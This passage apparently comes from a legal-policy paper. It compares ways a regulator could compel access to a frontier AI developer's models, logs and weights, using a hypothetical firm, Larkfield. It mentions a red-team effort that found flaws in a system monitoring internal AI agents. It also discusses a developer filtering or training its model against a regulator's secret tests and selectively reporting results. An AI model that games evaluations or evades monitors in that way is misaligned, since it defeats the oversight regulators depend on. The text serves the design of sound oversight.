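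| Access decision backed by fines | The developer | Access in the form the regulator specifies | Fourth Amendment, if no judge can review the decision first | EU: in force; France: the Commission acts; Australia: planned; Britain: needs a new Act | 1, 2 and readable logs for 3; 4 and 5 under supervision |
| Condition of registration or a licence | Developers above a threshold | Access agreed in advance | First Amendment, if officials control release | Britain and Australia: need a new Act; France and EU: would need to change EU law | 1, 2 and readable logs for 3 |
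| Independent auditor | The developer and the auditor | Access for the auditor and a report for the regulator | Fourth Amendment, if the auditor acts for the state | Britain: precedent in finance; EU, including France: Commission can appoint experts; Australia: plans to use a public institute | 1, 2 and 3, through the auditor |
| Supervised access on the premises | The developer | Rooms, accounts and staff help, but no copies | Fourth Amendment limits on inspections | Britain: Ofcom has a similar power; EU, including France: can require internal access but not force entry; Australia: plans could include it | 1, 2 and readable logs for 3; 4 and 5 under supervision |
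| Deposited or split keys | The developer and the keyholders | A key, before any dispute | Fourth Amendment, if keyholders release it without review | No general duty in any of them | 3; 4 only at high risk |

### Orders backed by prison or fines

A criminal key disclosure order is useful mainly for demand 3. It can send people to prison, which may worry a director more than a fine that the company pays. In the United States, aiming the order at individuals is also a weakness, because an engineer who remembers a passphrase may have a Fifth Amendment privilege that Larkfield lacks.

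An access decision avoids most of that difficulty by binding only the company. It can also require Larkfield to create an account, which a key disclosure order cannot. The EU's detailed rules for such decisions came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. France could not easily add a rival regulator, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. An American version would have to let developers go to a judge before complying, an option the hotel owners in *Patel* did not have.

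However, paying a fine may cost a developer less than complying. For Larkfield, the EU's maximum fine of €600 million equals about 11 days of revenue from the deployed model. If Larkfield expected its logs to halt sales for longer than that, it would lose less by refusing to hand them over, unless the refusal could also stop sales. The European Commission has some power to stop them. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act.

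### Access as a condition of a licence

Registration requires a developer to identify itself and accept certain duties, while a licence requires it to wait for permission. Either can include a duty to admit inspectors, and a developer that has accepted this duty in advance will find it harder to claim that an inspection was unexpected.

Mark and Scher describe three American licensing systems that could serve as templates. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug at successive stages, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it. Whether demand 2 succeeds depends on the stage at which a licence is required. If Larkfield needed a licence only to sell a model, it could use its internal model for years without one, whereas a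 licence to train large models would cover both of its models from the start.

The main American objection to requiring a licence to release a model is that the requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Mark and Scher expect licensing to survive even if courts treat models as speech, because its procedures protect developers. They think the government would have more trouble defending a scheme that made AI research secret. They also argue that agencies would need a new Act of Congress, and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

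Registration largely avoids the prior restraint problem and could impose the same duty of access. The takings cases suggest tying that duty closely to safety.

Licensing also needs smaller penalties alongside revocation, because developers know that few regulators would shut down a company over late logs. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of models that pose systemic risk, but not to obtain a licence. A separate French licence for the same models would probably conflict with the Act.

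### Independent auditors

An auditor can supply expertise that officials lack and keep a developer's secrets away from them. Illinois already requires large developers to hire a third party for an annual audit, as Charnock and colleagues note. British financial regulators can make a firm pay for a report by a "skilled person" the regulators have approved or chosen.

The design depends on who picks the auditor and who controls the report. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred people, calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought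 significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets.

A statute could settle much of this dispute by requiring two audit reports, a full one for the regulator and a public one with trade secrets removed. In the public report, the auditor could say whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* mentions having different auditors assess different parts of a company. No auditor would then learn all of Larkfield's secrets, but they might all miss a problem that spans several parts. Goyal and colleagues compare a few evaluators who have deep access inside companies to a larger, more independent pool of auditors who see less. The larger pool suits work that depends mostly on querying a model, such as measuring differences in how it treats two groups. Reviewing Larkfield's internal monitoring would need the deeper access.

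### Supervised access on the premises

Pilots in 2026 provide the best evidence about supervised access. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A six-day investigation at OpenAI was limited because the researchers lacked direct access to infrastructure data and had to delegate much of their analysis to often unreliable AI agents. A right of access therefore has to include enough time and staff to use it.

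OpenAI began a longer programme in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes and cooling-off periods. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

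When access depends on a developer's consent, the developer can obtain some control over what evaluators publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under one of the terms, Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company from a mistaken or careless remark, but it also lets the company keep an accurate and damaging one out of the report. A statute could instead give Larkfield a week to correct factual errors and let the regulator read the interview notes.

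Inspectors on site will also see secrets by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting inspectors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take offsite and imposing cooling-off periods. They also recommend that a developer give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it explain that reason. If this were law, Larkfield would have to justify each refusal.

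Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This approach suits Larkfield, which has made a public claim about the internal model, and that claim sensibly limits what inspectors need to see. But if regulators checked only claims, developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible. The law should therefore also let inspectors check whether developers meet their legal duties and investigate incidents.

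### Keys deposited in advance

Key deposit, usually called key escrow, means giving someone a key before any dispute arises. Larkfield could encrypt each test log with a fresh random key, then lock one copy of that key for itself and another for a depositary. If a judge approved a demand, the depositary would unlock its copy and the regulator could read the log, whether or not Larkfield cooperated.

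In the 1990s the US government promoted a version of this idea, the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that contained a government master key. Industry and the European Union resisted, and governments had abandoned the effort by 2000. When officials in Washington and London revived the demand for access to encrypted communications, fifteen computer scientists and security experts responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), which argues that whoever holds the keys to such access becomes a concentrated target, because a thief who takes them can read everything the authorities can.

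Telephone systems built to allow government wiretaps have already been abused and found insecure. In 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful wiretapping feature of a Vodafone switch to listen in on about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over ten years. The US National Security Agency found security problems in every wiretap-capable telephone switch submitted to it.

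Some of the critique does not apply to safety-test logs. Abelson and colleagues explain that storing keys offline or splitting them is impractical because police want keys quickly and use them secretly. An audit can usually wait a few days, and the developer can know about it. Access to the logs of a handful of developers is also much simpler to manage than access to the messages and phones of millions of people.

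Another objection is that deposit conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each message's key after use so that a later theft exposes little. This objection has less force for Larkfield, which has to keep its logs readable anyway. But if a copy of every log's key were encrypted with one depositary's key, a thief who stole that key could open every log they had copied. Larkfield should therefore change the depositary's key regularly. It should never deposit the key that seals its logs.

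Splitting the deposited key reduces the risk of theft. Suppose each keyholder has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year and the breaches are independent. If Britain, France, Australia and the United States each held a complete copy of the key, the chance of at least one copy leaking that year would be about 7.8%. If five keyholders held one share each and any three shares could open the logs, the chance of a thief obtaining at least three would be about 0.008%. The real figure would be higher if all five used the same flawed software. Larkfield could hold one share, but the other shares should be enough to open the logs, so that Larkfield cannot veto access.

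Splitting the key does not settle who should hold the parts. Abelson and colleagues ask whether American and Chinese authorities would ever accept the same escrow agent, and even the four friendly countries where Larkfield sells might each insist on their own keyholder. A duty to produce readable logs would cause fewer problems. Depositing keys is worth considering only for developers that might delete their own keys or refuse a valid order.

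### What a thief could take

The security objection is much stronger for demands 4 and 5, because nobody can recall stolen weights. No legal design changes this, so the replies to the objection all aim to keep copies of the weights from getting out.

A credential that expires each evening gives a thief only hours to use it. Making it read-only prevents tampering but not theft, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. The inspector's account should therefore be able to run queries and calculations on the weights but not open the files. A slow connection adds protection. If the weights took up one terabyte and the inspection terminal could send out only one megabit a second, copying them would take about 93 days.

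Hardware can store and use a key without revealing it, so a thief has to steal the device. This protection works only if nobody keeps a copy of the key elsewhere. Abelson and colleagues recount how, in 2011, attackers stole the seed keys for login devices sold by the security company RSA.

Liability gives inspectors a reason to be careful, but no plausible damages would make up for the theft of a leading model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists contractual liability and professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle secrets. If the inspectors were federal officials, the statute would also have to waive the government's immunity, because companies can sue the United States for damages only where it has consented.

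### Access records and secret tests

Access logs help a developer notice a theft, but they can also reveal the regulator's tests. If Larkfield saw the inspectors' questions, it could add a filter for them or train the model to answer them well. The EU's approach is to switch off the developer's logs, which protects the tests but weakens security.

Switching off the logs also relies on the developer's honesty. The questions have to reach Larkfield's servers for the model to answer them, and inspectors could not easily tell whether Larkfield had kept a copy. Lu describes confidential computing, which runs calculations on isolated hardware that the cloud company cannot see into. This could protect the questions if the inspectors, rather than Larkfield, controlled what ran on that hardware.

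A better compromise would let Larkfield see that a test is taking place but temporarily withhold its contents. Larkfield would see immediately which account was active, when, on which systems and how much data was leaving. An outside custodian would keep the questions and answers encrypted until the regulator had finished using them. Larkfield would receive a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if the record is altered, so neither side could change the records without being detected. The timing and volume of queries would still reveal something about the test, though inspectors could add irrelevant questions to disguise it.

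For demand 1, secrecy should take priority, because a stolen customer account does limited harm and the regulator could buy one without identifying itself. For demands 4 and 5, complete records matter more, because the possible loss is permanent and inspectors examining servers or weights have fewer secret questions to protect. The compromise is most useful for demand 2, which involves both secret tests and sensitive systems.

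### A model clause in outline

The following clause combines an access decision with supervised access. It could stand alone or form a condition of registration. The time limits are illustrative.

1. Addressee: the clause binds any company that develops models above a set threshold and covers models it uses only internally. The regulator serves orders on a senior officer whom the company has named in advance.
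2. Trigger: an order must be relevant to checking a public safety claim, a legal duty or a serious incident. It must name its purpose, the records or models it covers, and an end date no more than 90 days away.
3. Preservation: on receiving an order, the company must keep the named records and model versions unchanged and supply digital fingerprints of them.
4. Least intrusive form first: the regulator starts with readable records and an ordinary account. It may then require supervised queries to an internal model and, after that, temporary employee-level access on the premises. It must explain in writing why it needs each further step, and may skip a step that plainly could not answer its question. Only a judge may order the company to hand over a key, a master credential or a copy of the weights, on clear and convincing evidence that supervised access would not be enough.
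5. Employees: the duty belongs to the company, and no employee has to reveal a memorised key. If an employee objects that an answer or act could incriminate her and the regulator still requires it, prosecutors may not use it, or anything derived from it, against her. They may still prosecute her for lying.
6. Security: credentials expire daily and do not permit copying. The regulator ensures that access records exist and pays for losses that its negligence causes.
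7. Review: the company has five working days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow the order, and the judge should rule within ten more. The company need not give access in the meantime, but item 3 continues to apply.
8. Penalty: the company pays a daily fine based on its turnover. After 30 days, a judge may stop it from using or selling the model in question. Prison is available only for people who knowingly destroy or falsify records.

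Item 4 lets the regulator set the number of queries and the depth of access because the right amounts vary. In the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, scores for auditors who saw only the text ranged from 0.78 on one model to 0.91 on another, so a fixed rule that worked for one developer could fail for another. The power to skip steps matters most when a new model is much more capable than the last. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for such models in their earlier paper on external access.

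Item 5 protects an employee only when she objects and the regulator insists. If the protection were automatic, a guilty engineer could make herself very hard to prosecute by volunteering everything she had done. Its immunity is broader than British or Australian law would require, but an American regulator needs immunity this broad to override a valid Fifth Amendment claim.

The review in item 7 could delay access by up to fifteen working days, though the fingerprints reduce the risk. Larkfield could cheat by preserving a substitute model from the start, but earlier test logs and server records might expose the substitution.

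Under this clause, the regulator would first ask Larkfield for readable test logs and an account on the deployed model, and would not need the audit key. If forty test runs were missing from the logs, it could have Larkfield's staff repeat those tests on the internal model while inspectors watched. If the repeated tests produced worse results than Larkfield had announced, inspectors could use employee-level access to find out how the company had chosen which results to report. The regulator would have good reason to seek the master credential or the weights only if it had evidence that Larkfield was rigging the supervised tests, and even then a judge might prefer that an outside expert run the model on Larkfield's own servers.
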